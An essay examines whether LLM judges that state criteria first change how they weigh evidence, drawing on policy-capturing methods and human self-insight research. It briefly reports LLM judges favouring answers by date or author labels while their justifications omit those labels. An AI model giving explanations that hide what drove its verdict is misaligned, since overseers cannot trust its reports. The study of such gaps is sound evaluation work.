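# Does making a model state its criteria first change how it actually weighs evidence?

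## How can we tell what a judge really weighs?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares things such as other models' answers, student essays, job applicants, and medical or legal cases. People who set up these judges often ask them to write down their criteria before giving a verdict. The criteria may be a rubric, a written list of standards that sometimes includes weights or descriptions of score levels. Google Cloud recommends this practice in its service for evaluating AI systems, which generates a separate set of pass-or-fail tests for every prompt. An automatic rater then applies those tests to the answer. Google Cloud says this makes scores easier to interpret because each one is tied to a specific criterion. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a set-up typical of research on the subject, in which the judge first reads only the user's request, writes four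 to seven criteria as checkable questions, and then compares two answers against them.

Whether a judge's written criteria describe how it decides is a separate question from whether writing them changes how it decides. The criteria might perfectly describe a method the judge would have used anyway. Writing them might also change the judge's method substantially, but to one that still doesn't match the criteria.

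In the psychology of judgement, a cue is a piece of information about a case that can move the judgement, such as a test score or the length of an answer. Researchers who study choice call it an attribute. A cue's revealed weight is how strongly it moves a judge's verdicts, estimated from many verdicts. Its stated weight is how important the judge says it is. A policy is the whole set of weights a judge applies across cases, and self-insight is how closely the stated weights match the revealed ones.

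We have to infer a judge's weights from its verdicts, because its own explanation can omit a cue that mattered. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers with a date or a type of author. LLM judges favoured answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950, and answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as machine-written, yet their justifications never mentioned the labels. People also often describe their own weights poorly.

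### Policy capturing

The usual way to estimate revealed weights is policy capturing, also known as judgement analysis. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace it to a 1955 paper by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Ten clinicians had estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from a Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients, then used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other half. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85, so the weighted sums reproduced most of the clinicians' judgements.

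A later study of British bail decisions, by Dhami and Ayton, illustrates the procedure. The researchers wrote 41 hypothetical cases that varied in nine cues, including the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's community ties. They sent the cases to 81 judges, who chose unconditional bail, bail with conditions or custody for each one. Seven of the cases were duplicates, included to check how consistently each judge treated the same facts. The researchers left another seven out of the fitting so they could test the finished model on them. The judges ranked the cues by importance only after deciding every case, so the ranking could not influence their decisions.

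The last step is a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights with which the cues best predict the verdicts. For a numerical score the equation is

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

where Y is the judge's score, the Xs are the values of the cues, the βs are the revealed weights and ε is whatever the cues leave unexplained. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give this as the judge's half of the lens model. That model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised, treats a judge as someone who views an uncertain fact through a set of imperfect cues. One equation relates the cues to the fact and another relates them to the judgement. Where nobody knows the right answer, or where only the policy is of interest, researchers drop the equation for the fact and keep the judge's. The correlation between a judge's actual verdicts and those the equation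 predicts, written Rₛ, measures how consistently the judge applies the policy. It averaged 0.80 over the 259 task environments in Karelaia and Hogarth's review.

A verdict of yes or no calls for a logistic regression, which predicts a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ))

Here a weight of 1.2 means that each additional unit of the cue multiplies the odds of a yes by about 3.3. The intercept, b, sets the odds of a yes when every cue is zero.

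Language models suit this method well because they can judge far more cases than a person can. The human participants in Karelaia and Hogarth's review made 88 judgements each on average. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work at the freelance marketplace Malt, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 pairings of a freelance software developer with a project. They built 10,800 profiles from every combination of their chosen cues and matched each with 16 project descriptions. The model rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10, three times per pairing, and the researchers regressed the average score on the cues.

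The researchers measured each penalty against a candidate who fitted the project in every respect. Too little experience lowered the score most, by 2.25 points. Having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2 points, distant technical skills by 0.7, and a preference for remote work when the client wanted someone on site by 0.5. A bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by only 0.06, and the average effect of a female or Arabic-sounding name was close to zero. The weighted sum explained 90% of the variance in the scores. Because the researchers varied each cue independently, the weights can count as causal effects on the score.

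The freelancer study's prompt asked for a justification, but only after the score. A language model writes its answer in order, so the justification could not have influenced the score. Criteria stated before a verdict can influence it, so the study measures the policy without that influence.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the logistic version on judges that choose between two answers. They collected the verdicts of 21 LLM judges on 50,013 pairs of answers, along with each judge's separate comparisons of the answers on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. A judge's weights agreed closely when fitted on different parts of the data, with reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986, while the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. An LLM judge's policy is therefore stable enough to measure, and differs enough from other judges' policies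 for a change in it to be visible. Cao and colleagues add that the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation, a caution that applies to every study of this kind.

### Three effects of stating criteria

If a judge's verdicts change after it writes its criteria, it may have reweighted the cues, so that some now count for more relative to others. But the verdicts could also change without any reweighting, because the judge has become less erratic, or stricter or more lenient with everyone.

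An imaginary hiring model receives three cues: a skill test, years of experience and the prestige of the applicant's school. Each cue is scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A researcher estimates logistic weights of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6 from the model's verdicts, or 50, 25 and 25 percent of their total. When asked how it weighs the cues, the model gives 60, 30 and 10 percent. The table shows two results the researcher might get after making the model state these criteria before judging.

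| | Logistic weights | Shares (%) | Total distance from stated shares | Cosine with the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated criteria | 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 | 50, 25, 25 | 30 points | 1.00 |
| More consistent | 2.4, 1.2, 1.2 | 50, 25, 25 | 30 points | 1.00 |
| Reweighted | 1.8, 0.6, 0 | 75, 25, 0 | 30 points | 0.90 |

In the middle row every weight has doubled, so the skill test still counts for exactly as much relative to the other cues. An applicant one unit above average on the test and one unit below on both experience and prestige has a total of zero under both the old and the doubled weights, which means a 50% chance of a yes when the intercept is zero. Doubling the weights moves the chances in clearer cases further from 50%. An applicant one unit above average on the test and average otherwise goes from a 77% chance of a yes to 92%.

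Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain why all the weights move together. The size of a logistic weight reflects how much a cue matters compared with everything the equation leaves out. If the left-out factors lose influence, every weight grows by the same proportion. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* likewise treats a shared rise or fall in the weights as a change in how random the choices are. A language model can look random in this sense even when its answers barely change between runs. Hoffmann and colleagues set their model to give nearly the same answer each time, and only 2.48% of the pairings got different scores over three runs. In a model like that, the unexplained part comes less from chance than from details outside the list of cues, or from a policy that a weighted sum fits badly.

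The bottom row shows real reweighting. The applicant with the strong test and the weak record now has a 77% chance, up from 50%. Yet the policy is no closer to the stated one. The skill test's share went from 10 points below the stated 60% to 15 points above it, while prestige went from 15 points above its stated 10% to 10 points below. Experience is 5 points short in both cases, so the differences total 30 points both before and after. A researcher who looked only at the gap between stated and revealed weights would report that stating the criteria had no effect, when it had removed prestige from the decision.

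A change in strictness shows up in the intercept. If the intercept falls from 0 to −1 and the weights stay the same, the applicant who is one unit above average on the test drops from a 77% chance to 55%, and everyone else's chances fall too. Instructions can have large effects on strictness. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), changing a safety rubric's wording from strict to lenient flipped between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the flips went from unsafe to safe. We would expect this pattern if the intercept changed, although a count of flips cannot rule out that the weights changed too.

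Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, offer more direct evidence that the threshold can move without a change in sensitivity. They asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one, and used a fixed rule to compute how much the tool would help. They fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers. Its slope measures sensitivity, or how well the model tells good uses from bad, and the point where it crosses 50% is the threshold. Two releases of the same model, equal in size, had thresholds on opposite sides of zero. When the researchers retrained four models to be more willing to act, the threshold shifted but the slope did not change significantly. The experiment separates strictness from sensitivity, but its evidence scale has only one dimension, so it cannot show how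 models balance several cues.

When a judge becomes more consistent, the intercept also grows in size along with the weights. In the hiring model, an intercept of −0.6 with the old weights marks the same threshold as one of −1.2 with the doubled weights. The comparison should therefore use the crossing point, which is how good an applicant must be to have an even chance.

### Measuring agreement between policies

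The cosine in the table is a common measure of how similar two sets of weights are. It multiplies the weights cue by cue, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two sets, so doubling every weight doesn't change it. For the old and the reweighted policy it is (1.2 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0) / (1.47 × 1.90), or about 0.90. The model has stopped using a cue that carried a quarter of the weight, yet this value may make the two policies look nearly identical. Cosines tend to be high when all weights are positive.

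Different measures can also give different answers. The reweighted policy is exactly as far from the stated one as the old policy was when measured by total distance. It is slightly closer by cosine similarity, at 0.98 instead of 0.96, and much closer by correlation, which rises from 0.92 to almost 1. Correlation ignores how spread out the weights are, and the new policy is roughly the stated one with larger differences between its weights. A correlation based on only three cues is also unreliable. Researchers should choose the measure before seeing the results and report the weights themselves.

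One can also compare policies by the verdicts they imply. The lens model equation does this. Its original purpose was to relate a judge to the true state of affairs, but a second judge, or the same judge under another condition, can take the place of the truth:

r = G R₁ R₂ + C √(1 − R₁²) √(1 − R₂²)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, and R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each judge applies its policy. G is the correlation between the verdicts that the two fitted equations predict, so it measures how well the policies match. C is the correlation between the parts of the verdicts that the equations don't predict. If the cues are uncorrelated and equally spread, G equals the cosine between the two judges' weights.

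The equation shows why raw agreement between verdicts is a poor guide to how judges weigh evidence. If two judges have identical policies (G = 1), each has a consistency of 0.80, and C is zero, their verdicts will correlate at only 0.64. Dhami and Mumpower describe this as false disagreement, since the judges share a policy but reach different verdicts because neither applies it steadily. Likewise, an LLM judge that changes many verdicts after writing criteria may not have changed any of its weights.

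### The comparison that would answer the question

A researcher could test whether stating criteria changes how a model weighs evidence by having it judge the same cases under four conditions: with no criteria, after writing its own, after reading criteria that another judge wrote, and after unrelated text of the same length. In each condition, the researcher would estimate from the model's judgments how much weight it gives each kind of evidence.

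The unrelated text is there because extra text can change a model's answers even when it is meaningless. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that inserting filler such as full stops or line breaks raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 12 percentage points, though some filler lowered it badly. If unrelated text changes how the judge weighs evidence as much as criteria do, the content of the criteria is not responsible for the change.

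If a model's own criteria don't change its weights, they may have had no effect, or they may have accurately described the policy it already had, so that following them would change nothing. Criteria from another judge with a different policy can separate these explanations. If they shift the weights towards that judge's policy, the model does respond to criteria, and its own already matched its policy. If they don't shift the weights either, the model probably doesn't respond to criteria. Both sets of criteria might also shift the weights in the same direction regardless of their content, which would suggest that having any list of criteria affects the weights.

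In such an experiment, the model should write its criteria before it sees the case, or it may tailor them to a verdict it already leans towards. It should write a new list many times, because a thousand verdicts that follow one list give a precise estimate of only that list's effect. Researchers also need stated weights from the condition without criteria, but there they must ask for them after the verdicts, as was done with the bail judges. Even two halves of the same condition will yield slightly different weights, so a difference between conditions counts as a change of policy only if it exceeds this variation.

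The verdict has to take the same form with and without stated criteria. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank three freelancers instead of scoring them singly, skills became by far the most influential cue, and the weights of experience and reputation dropped sharply. Rubrics often introduce a new format, such as a score for each criterion. If the format changes along with the criteria, we cannot tell which of the two changed the weights.

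### Where the estimates go wrong

In real data, cues tend to be correlated. Applicants from prestigious schools may also do well on skill tests, which makes it hard to tell from a regression which of the two the judge responded to. If every pair of cues in the hiring example correlated at 0.8, the verdicts predicted by the old policy and the reweighted one would correlate at 0.99. An experiment would need a great many cases to detect that the model had stopped using school prestige. Dhami and Mumpower call the human version "false agreement", where two people reach similar judgements by different policies because the cues overlap.

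Some measures of a cue's importance also change with the correlation between cues, even when the judge weighs the cues in the same way. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) estimated how 14 people weighed cues under three patterns of correlation between them. The standardised weights and the simple correlations between cue and verdict changed significantly across the patterns, but the raw regression weights, which give the change in the verdict per unit of the cue, did not.

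Varying every cue independently, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, removes the problem but produces a mix of cases unlike any that a recruiter meets. Hammond, following Brunswik, held that the cases in an experiment should have the same statistical properties as the situation being studied. Independent cues still seem the better choice for testing whether stating criteria changes the weights, since all the conditions share the same artificial cases. But measuring how much a change would matter in practice requires realistic cases.

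A cue that hardly varies will look unimportant. Suppose the hiring model adds 0.1 to its total for each point on the skill test. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standardised weight is 1.2, as in the example. Among applicants who have already passed a screening, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the weight is 0.3, and the skill test's share of the policy falls from 50 to 20 percent even though the model still adds 0.1 per point. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, found that theories of judgement did not agree on whether such range effects belong in the weight at all. Range effects complicate any test of self-insight. If a judge says skills count for 60 percent, its answer may refer to applicants in general, and the mismatch with its revealed weight may come from the choice of cases. Telling the judge the range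 of each cue when asking for its weights addresses this problem.

A weighted sum may also be a poor description of how a judge scores. In the freelancer study, the model gave lower scores to candidates who asked for more than the client's daily rate, and also to those who asked for less. In its explanations, it described a low rate as a sign of inexperience. A straight line fitted to those scores would be nearly flat, suggesting that the rate hardly mattered, even though deviations from the client's rate lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Hoffmann and colleagues detected the effect because they gave each level of the rate its own weight. Average weights can also hide interactions. An Arabic-sounding name barely changed the average score, but it reduced the penalty for too little experience by 0.07 points and increased the penalty for having no reputation by about the same amount.

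Stated criteria could plausibly change the shape of a policy more than its weights. A judge that writes "at least five years of experience" may turn a gradual preference into a cutoff, yet a linear model fitted before and after might give experience much the same weight. A high R² is only weak evidence against this, since a weighted sum can closely imitate rules that work quite differently. Dhami and Mumpower note that researchers have also described human policies successfully with simple rules that use a single cue. A better check is to fit a more flexible model to the same verdicts. In the freelancer study, such a model explained 93% of the variance and the weighted sum explained 90%, so the weighted sum missed little. Each condition needs its own check, because a policy that is close to linear without criteria may not stay that way once the judge has written them.

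## How well do people know the weights they use?

Psychologists have long thought that people describe their own weights poorly. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed a field of several hundred studies and reported that people overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. In a 1970 experiment by Summers and colleagues, 131 students judged the economic prospects of underdeveloped nations from four cues. Afterwards, 98% said they had used all four, but regressions on their judgements indicated that only 26% had. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a doctoral thesis on British family doctors, reviews this experiment and many like it.

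In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson extended this doubt to people's explanations of their behaviour in general. Harries summarises their evidence as showing that people failed to mention factors that had influenced them and named factors that had not. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people base such explanations on theories they already hold about what would plausibly cause a given response. On this view, an accurate explanation doesn't prove that the person introspected, because an observer with the same theories could have given it too.

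### Seven ways of asking

People might know their weights but fail to convey them because researchers ask in the wrong way. Cook and Stewart tested this in 1975. Groups of 16 to 29 faculty members and graduate students judged 50 applicants for financial aid, each described by three cues, and 50 applicants to a graduate school, each described by seven. Each group then used a different method to describe their weights. The table, with figures from Harries's review, gives the percentage of variance in people's judgements explained by their stated weights and, in brackets, by their revealed weights.

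| How people described their weights | Financial aid, 3 cues | Graduate school, 7 cues |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 points among the cues | 75 (79) | 58 (73) |
| Rating each cue | 76 (82) | 49 (69) |
| Comparing cues in pairs | 72 (82) | 49 (71) |
| Scoring each cue relative to a moderately important one | 74 (81) | 54 (69) |
| Estimating how many judgements each cue influenced | 75 (82) | 55 (76) |
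| Giving a likely judgement for each value of a cue, and dividing 100 points | 72 (81) | 50 (67) |
| Rating the importance of each value of each cue | 75 (83) | 52 (70) |

The method made little difference, and the number of cues mattered far more. Even the last method, which let people describe a nonlinear policy, did no better than having them divide 100 points among the cues.

These percentages make self-insight look better than it was. John and Edwards (1978) explain in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* that when cues are uncorrelated or positively correlated, almost any set of positive weights produces similar totals. In Cook and Stewart's data, giving every cue the same weight explained 62% of the variance for financial aid and 39% for graduate school. The revealed weights explained 80% and 66% after a correction for overfitting, and the stated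 weights averaged 74% and 53%. The stated weights therefore achieved about two-thirds of the revealed weights' improvement over equal weights for financial aid, which had three cues, and about half of it for graduate school, which had seven.

### What people mean by importance

John and Edwards rejected Slovic and Lichtenstein's conclusion, partly because many early studies measured a cue's importance by its share of the explained variance, which grows with the square of its weight. Suppose a judge's scores depend on three uncorrelated cues with standardised weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Those are 57, 29 and 14 percent of the total weight, but the cues account for 76, 19 and 5 percent of the explained variance. A judge who reports 57, 29 and 14 has described the policy perfectly, but a researcher who compares that answer with the variance shares will conclude that the judge understates the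 major cue and overstates the minor ones, which is the error Slovic and Lichtenstein reported.

People seem to think of a cue's importance as how far their judgement moves when the cue changes. In 1976 Brehmer and Qvarnström told people how heavily to weigh two cues relative to each other, then estimated the weights from their judgements. John and Edwards report that people's understanding of weight corresponded to the slopes of their judgements, not to the variance shares. An earlier study by Slovic found similar results for two stockbrokers, whose stated weights agreed closely with the size of each cue's effect, while the variance shares were more extreme than either.

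The finding that students use fewer cues than they think has a different weakness. Summers and colleagues counted a cue as used only if its weight differed significantly from zero. With 175 cases and a typical student's consistency, a cue with a standardised weight of 0.1 would fail that test about half the time, even if the cues were uncorrelated, so some of the students who said they had used all four cues were probably right.

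The choice of statistic cannot explain every discrepancy. In 1972 Slovic and colleagues compared stated weights with effect sizes, which are on the right scale, for eight cues about company shares. Students' average stated and revealed weights correlated at 0.79, but stockbrokers' at only 0.34. Slovic suggested that the brokers had come to judge shares automatically and no longer noticed how, whereas the students had learned the steps recently. That is plausible, but with only eight cues, a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

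### The tacit policies of doctors

If practice makes judgement automatic, experienced doctors should have trouble describing how they decide. Harries calls the policy a judge can put into words "explicit", or stated, and the policy the judge's verdicts reveal "tacit". Other writers use "articulated" instead of "explicit". A judge's explicit and tacit policies can differ even when the judge is honest.

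Harries asked British family doctors how likely they would be to prescribe a drug to each of a series of hypothetical patients. Thirty-three doctors did this for cholesterol-lowering drugs, 34 for drugs that prevent migraine and 12 for hormone replacement therapy. Afterwards, they rated the importance of the cues. On average, only four of the 12 or 13 cues detectably influenced a doctor's decisions, and the doctors overrated the importance of certain cues. Harries compared the ratings with standardised regression weights rather than variance shares, so the squaring problem does not explain this result.

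The doctors' explicit policies also resembled one another more than their tacit policies did. Some of that difference must come from estimation error, which makes the weights inferred from their decisions look more varied than they are. But Harries also found support for the idea that doctors describe how such decisions ought to be made, as they might have learned from a textbook.

In a further experiment, thirty of the doctors made decisions about another set of patients, but this time they saw a cue only if they asked for it. The importance ratings matched how often doctors looked at each cue more closely than how strongly it affected their decisions. This suggests that the ratings may partly have reflected what the doctors paid attention to. For example, a doctor who checks every patient's blood pressure might call it very important even though it seldom changes what they prescribe.

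Some policies are also hard to express as one number per cue. In Harries's last study, 36 doctors judged 100 patients' risk of heart disease and said how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. They prescribed only to patients they rated as high-risk, but some doctors withheld the drug from high-risk patients because they smoked. So smoking can favour the drug by raising a patient's perceived risk, and also count directly against prescribing it. Harries tested whether the gap between explicit and tacit policies came from fitting straight-line models to decisions like these, and concluded that it did not.

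Results from other studies of doctors vary widely. In a 1981 study of judgements about depression, Fisch and colleagues had doctors draw their weights as slices of a pie chart. According to Harries's review, the stated weights explained 49% of the variance in the judgements, compared with 25% for equal weights and 75% for revealed weights. The stated weights thus achieved about half of the possible improvement over equal weights, as with Cook and Stewart's seven cues. But in a 1986 study of rheumatoid arthritis assessments by Kirwan and colleagues, stated weights predicted worse than equal weights for 49 of 89 doctors.

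### Recognising one's own policy

People may know their policies but be unable to express them as numbers. Reilly and Doherty tested this in a 1989 paper and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992) by asking people to recognise a policy instead of stating one. In the 1989 study, 40 students judged 115 jobs, each described by 19 cues. Their stated weights correlated with their revealed ones at only 0.20 or 0.44 on average, depending on whether they stated them before or after the task. But when the students looked at everyone's revealed weights, they picked out their own far more often than expected by chance.

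This result shows some self-insight, but perhaps no more than the stated weights do. Harries points out that policies are easier to tell apart when they are less alike. A student who cared mainly about salary, in a group where few others did, could recognise their own profile by its one tall bar, without knowing the other 18 weights. Harries also gave family doctors a recognition task, with policies drawn as bar charts, and rejected the idea that the doctors had self-insight but could not state it. A 2000 paper by Harries, Evans and Dennis also examines doctors' self-insight.

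Researchers can also avoid numerical weights by having people explain their policies to someone else. Harries cites a 1983 study by Ekegren in which people described their policies well enough for others to reproduce their judgements. In a later experiment by Mathews and colleagues, people who followed a learner's instructions did better than chance but always worse than the learner, so the learners evidently left some of what they knew out of their instructions.

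### How much of the gap is noise?

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, observes that any test of self-insight requires the researcher to recover the judge's policy from their verdicts, and the judge to describe that policy in the form the researcher asks for. If either fails, the judge appears to lack self-insight.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, estimated how much of the gap between people's stated weights and the weights revealed by their choices comes from error in inferring the revealed weights. They had 191 people make 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test scores. The participants then stated how much their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across participants, the correlation between stated and revealed weights averaged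 0.52 over the seven attributes. Cash and Oppenheimer then simulated people who always chose by exactly the weights the participants had stated. Even for these simulated people, stated and revealed weights correlated at only 0.79.

Two further studies gave similar results. The correlation was 0.54 for parents of high-school children, compared with 0.77 in simulation, and 0.48 for people who judged schools on a different set of attributes, compared with 0.79. So roughly 40 to 50 percent of the shortfall from a perfect correlation appeared even in simulations where everyone had full self-insight.

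The true figure is probably higher, because real people sometimes choose erratically and the simulated people never did. Someone who knows their own policy but applies it inconsistently would score below 0.79. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that people's self-knowledge was limited even after allowing for noise. Their benchmark supports that conclusion only if participants chose fairly consistently, which the studies could have tested by presenting some choices twice. The gap between stated and revealed weights also matters less for decisions. Replacing the revealed weights with the stated ones would have changed between 16% and 21% of the choices across their studies.

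Sometimes a regression is a worse guide to a person's values than the weights the person states. In 1971 Huber, Daneshgar and Ford asked job seekers to evaluate jobs and state their weights, then waited to see which job each person took. John and Edwards report that the stated weights ranked that job first for 18 of the 30 people, while the regression weights did so for only nine. If the researchers had assumed the regression weights were correct, they would have mistaken errors in the estimates for errors by the job seekers.

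Correlated cues do not seem to be a general explanation for poor self-insight. In a 1992 study, Reilly and Doherty had 77 students assess possible room-mates from either six or twelve cues. The cues were uncorrelated for some students and correlated as they are in life for others. Harries gives the average agreement between stated and revealed weights on Fisher's z, which stretches out high correlations. With six cues, it was 0.43 for the uncorrelated cases and 0.66 for the realistic ones, and with twelve cues it was 0.69 and 0.92. Correlated cues can make a single person's weights hard to estimate, but in this experiment apparent self-insight was higher when the cues were correlated. The students may have judged more consistently when the cases resembled real people.

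### Introspection or inference?

In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), Lagnado and colleagues challenged the view that people judge well without knowing how. In three experiments, people learned to predict an outcome from four cues that were only probabilistically related to it. The researchers developed new measures of what participants knew and used "rolling" regressions to estimate their cue weights repeatedly as they learned. Because a learner's weights change, a single regression can mislead by averaging early and late policies into one the learner may never have used. Participants had accurate knowledge of both the task and their own judgement processes.

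The highest recent correlations come from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each one. In two studies the options were hypothetical homes to rent, and the correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights their choices revealed averaged 0.80 and 0.86. In a third study the options were real films, participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen, and the correlation was 0.57. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for the homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

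Morris and colleagues fitted simplifying rules, such as deciding on a single attribute, as well as a full weighted sum of cues. The weighted sum described only 40% of participants best. They argue that earlier studies misjudged self-insight by fitting the weighted sum to everybody. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about who should receive a donated kidney. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, and four changed their opinions during the interview. Studies that fit only a weighted sum could miss both. However, Harries still found poor self-insight among the doctors after choosing a better model, so Morris and colleagues' explanation may hold for some tasks and not others.

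To separate introspection from inference, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the participant's weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, or about 0.63 and 0.32. People therefore know something about their weights that an attentive observer cannot infer from the same choices. But the observers' correlation of 0.63 for homes also means that people can guess someone else's weights fairly well from general knowledge and observation.

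Differences in method partly explain why home seekers scored 0.80 and parents choosing schools scored 0.54. Morris and colleagues computed a correlation for each person across attributes. If nearly everyone cares more about one attribute than another, a participant can score well by stating the common view. Cash and Oppenheimer computed a correlation for each attribute across people, so stating the common view didn't help, and participants had to know how their own weights differed from other people's. Morris and colleagues also had 100 choices per person instead of 14, which makes the revealed weights less noisy. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, which people rarely do in daily life.

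About half of the participants who chose homes relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a correlation close to 1. Without these participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. The method of choosing was harder to report than the weights. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly identified which combination of simplifying rules they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

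### What people want from AI responses

In most of these experiments, people saw the cues set out and labelled. Someone rating an AI model's answer has to find the cues in the text, and may never think of some of them as cues. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this situation using an existing dataset in which 1,396 people first rated how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them, including factuality, helpfulness and safety. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models, usually comparing up to four answers to the same prompt.

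Chen and colleagues first measured each attribute through features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factual and informative content. By this measure, people who gave an attribute higher priority did not detectably reward it more in their ratings. Stated priorities did match ratings when the researchers instead measured the attributes by how other participants had perceived each model. When they included both measures in the same analysis, each standard deviation of extra priority was associated with 0.85 more points of reward on a 100-point scale for the perceived attribute, and with no more reward for the text feature.

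Most of the text features were poor stand-ins for what people perceived. The density of numbers and names was almost unrelated to how factual people found a response, while longer responses seemed more factual. A researcher who had used only the text features would have reported that people don't know what they want from AI. The better match with perceptions needs some caution, because the perception scores average over many raters and describe a model as a whole instead of a particular response. The survey also asked what mattered in an AI model generally, not how participants had weighed the responses they rated, so the gap includes any difference between people's general values and what they wanted from a particular answer.

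Length had the strongest link to ratings of any feature, although the survey had never mentioned it. Among answers to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more points. People's relative priorities over the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length, but specific requests in their written comments did. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Oddly, requests in the same conversation showed no such relationship. The researchers' automatic coding also caught only about a fifth of all requests about length.

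Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate weights for each person, but the estimates were mostly noise. When they split each participant's conversations into two halves, the weights from one half correlated with those from the other at only 0.02. The correlations were just as low, at 0.01 to 0.04, when the researchers simulated people with stable differences of the size they had estimated, so the result doesn't mean that people have no stable weights to report. With a median of six conversations per person, the researchers could tell that people differ in how much they reward length, but not whether a particular person's stated priorities are wrong.

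## Do people judge differently after stating their criteria?

In most experiments on self-insight, people judge first and then describe how they weighed the evidence. Reversing the order can show whether the description changes the judgement. Some psychologists asked people to explain why they liked or disliked something before rating it, and explaining often changed their ratings. Others had people commit to a standard before seeing the evidence, and in some experiments this removed a bias.

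### Explaining a preference first

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed with the experts less than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

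Wilson and Schooler think the two tasks did this in different ways. Analysing reasons drew the students' attention to poor criteria, which they then used to choose. Rating every attribute made judgements more moderate, so the courses seemed more alike. The second task is closer to filling in a rubric, and its effect looks more like shrinking all the weights than changing their proportions.

Agreement with experts is a debatable measure of quality, since a person can enjoy a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore tested whether people stayed happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they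 liked or disliked each poster. The rest, the control group, wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject and university.

The students then rated each poster from 1 to 9. The table gives the average ratings, with separate rows for students who had taken fewer or more art courses.

| | Art posters, no reasons | Art posters, after reasons | Humorous posters, no reasons | Humorous posters, after reasons |
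|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 7.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Fewer art courses | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| More art courses | 6.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Writing reasons cut the students' preference for the art posters from 3.2 points to 0.6. When the experimenter offered each student a poster to take home, 14 of the 22 who had written reasons took an art poster, compared with 20 of the 21 who had not.

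Wilson and colleagues attribute this to people often not knowing why they feel as they do, so they name features that come to mind readily, are easy to put into words and sound plausible. Someone who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. They may then adopt the less favourable opinion that those reasons imply.

The students' reasons fit this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. Students who wrote no reasons overwhelmingly preferred the art. The opinion implied by a student's reasons correlated with her ratings at 0.93 on average. That correlation doesn't show that the reasons changed the ratings, because a student who already liked a poster would also write favourable things about it. The difference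 between the two groups is evidence of a causal effect because Wilson and colleagues assigned students to them at random.

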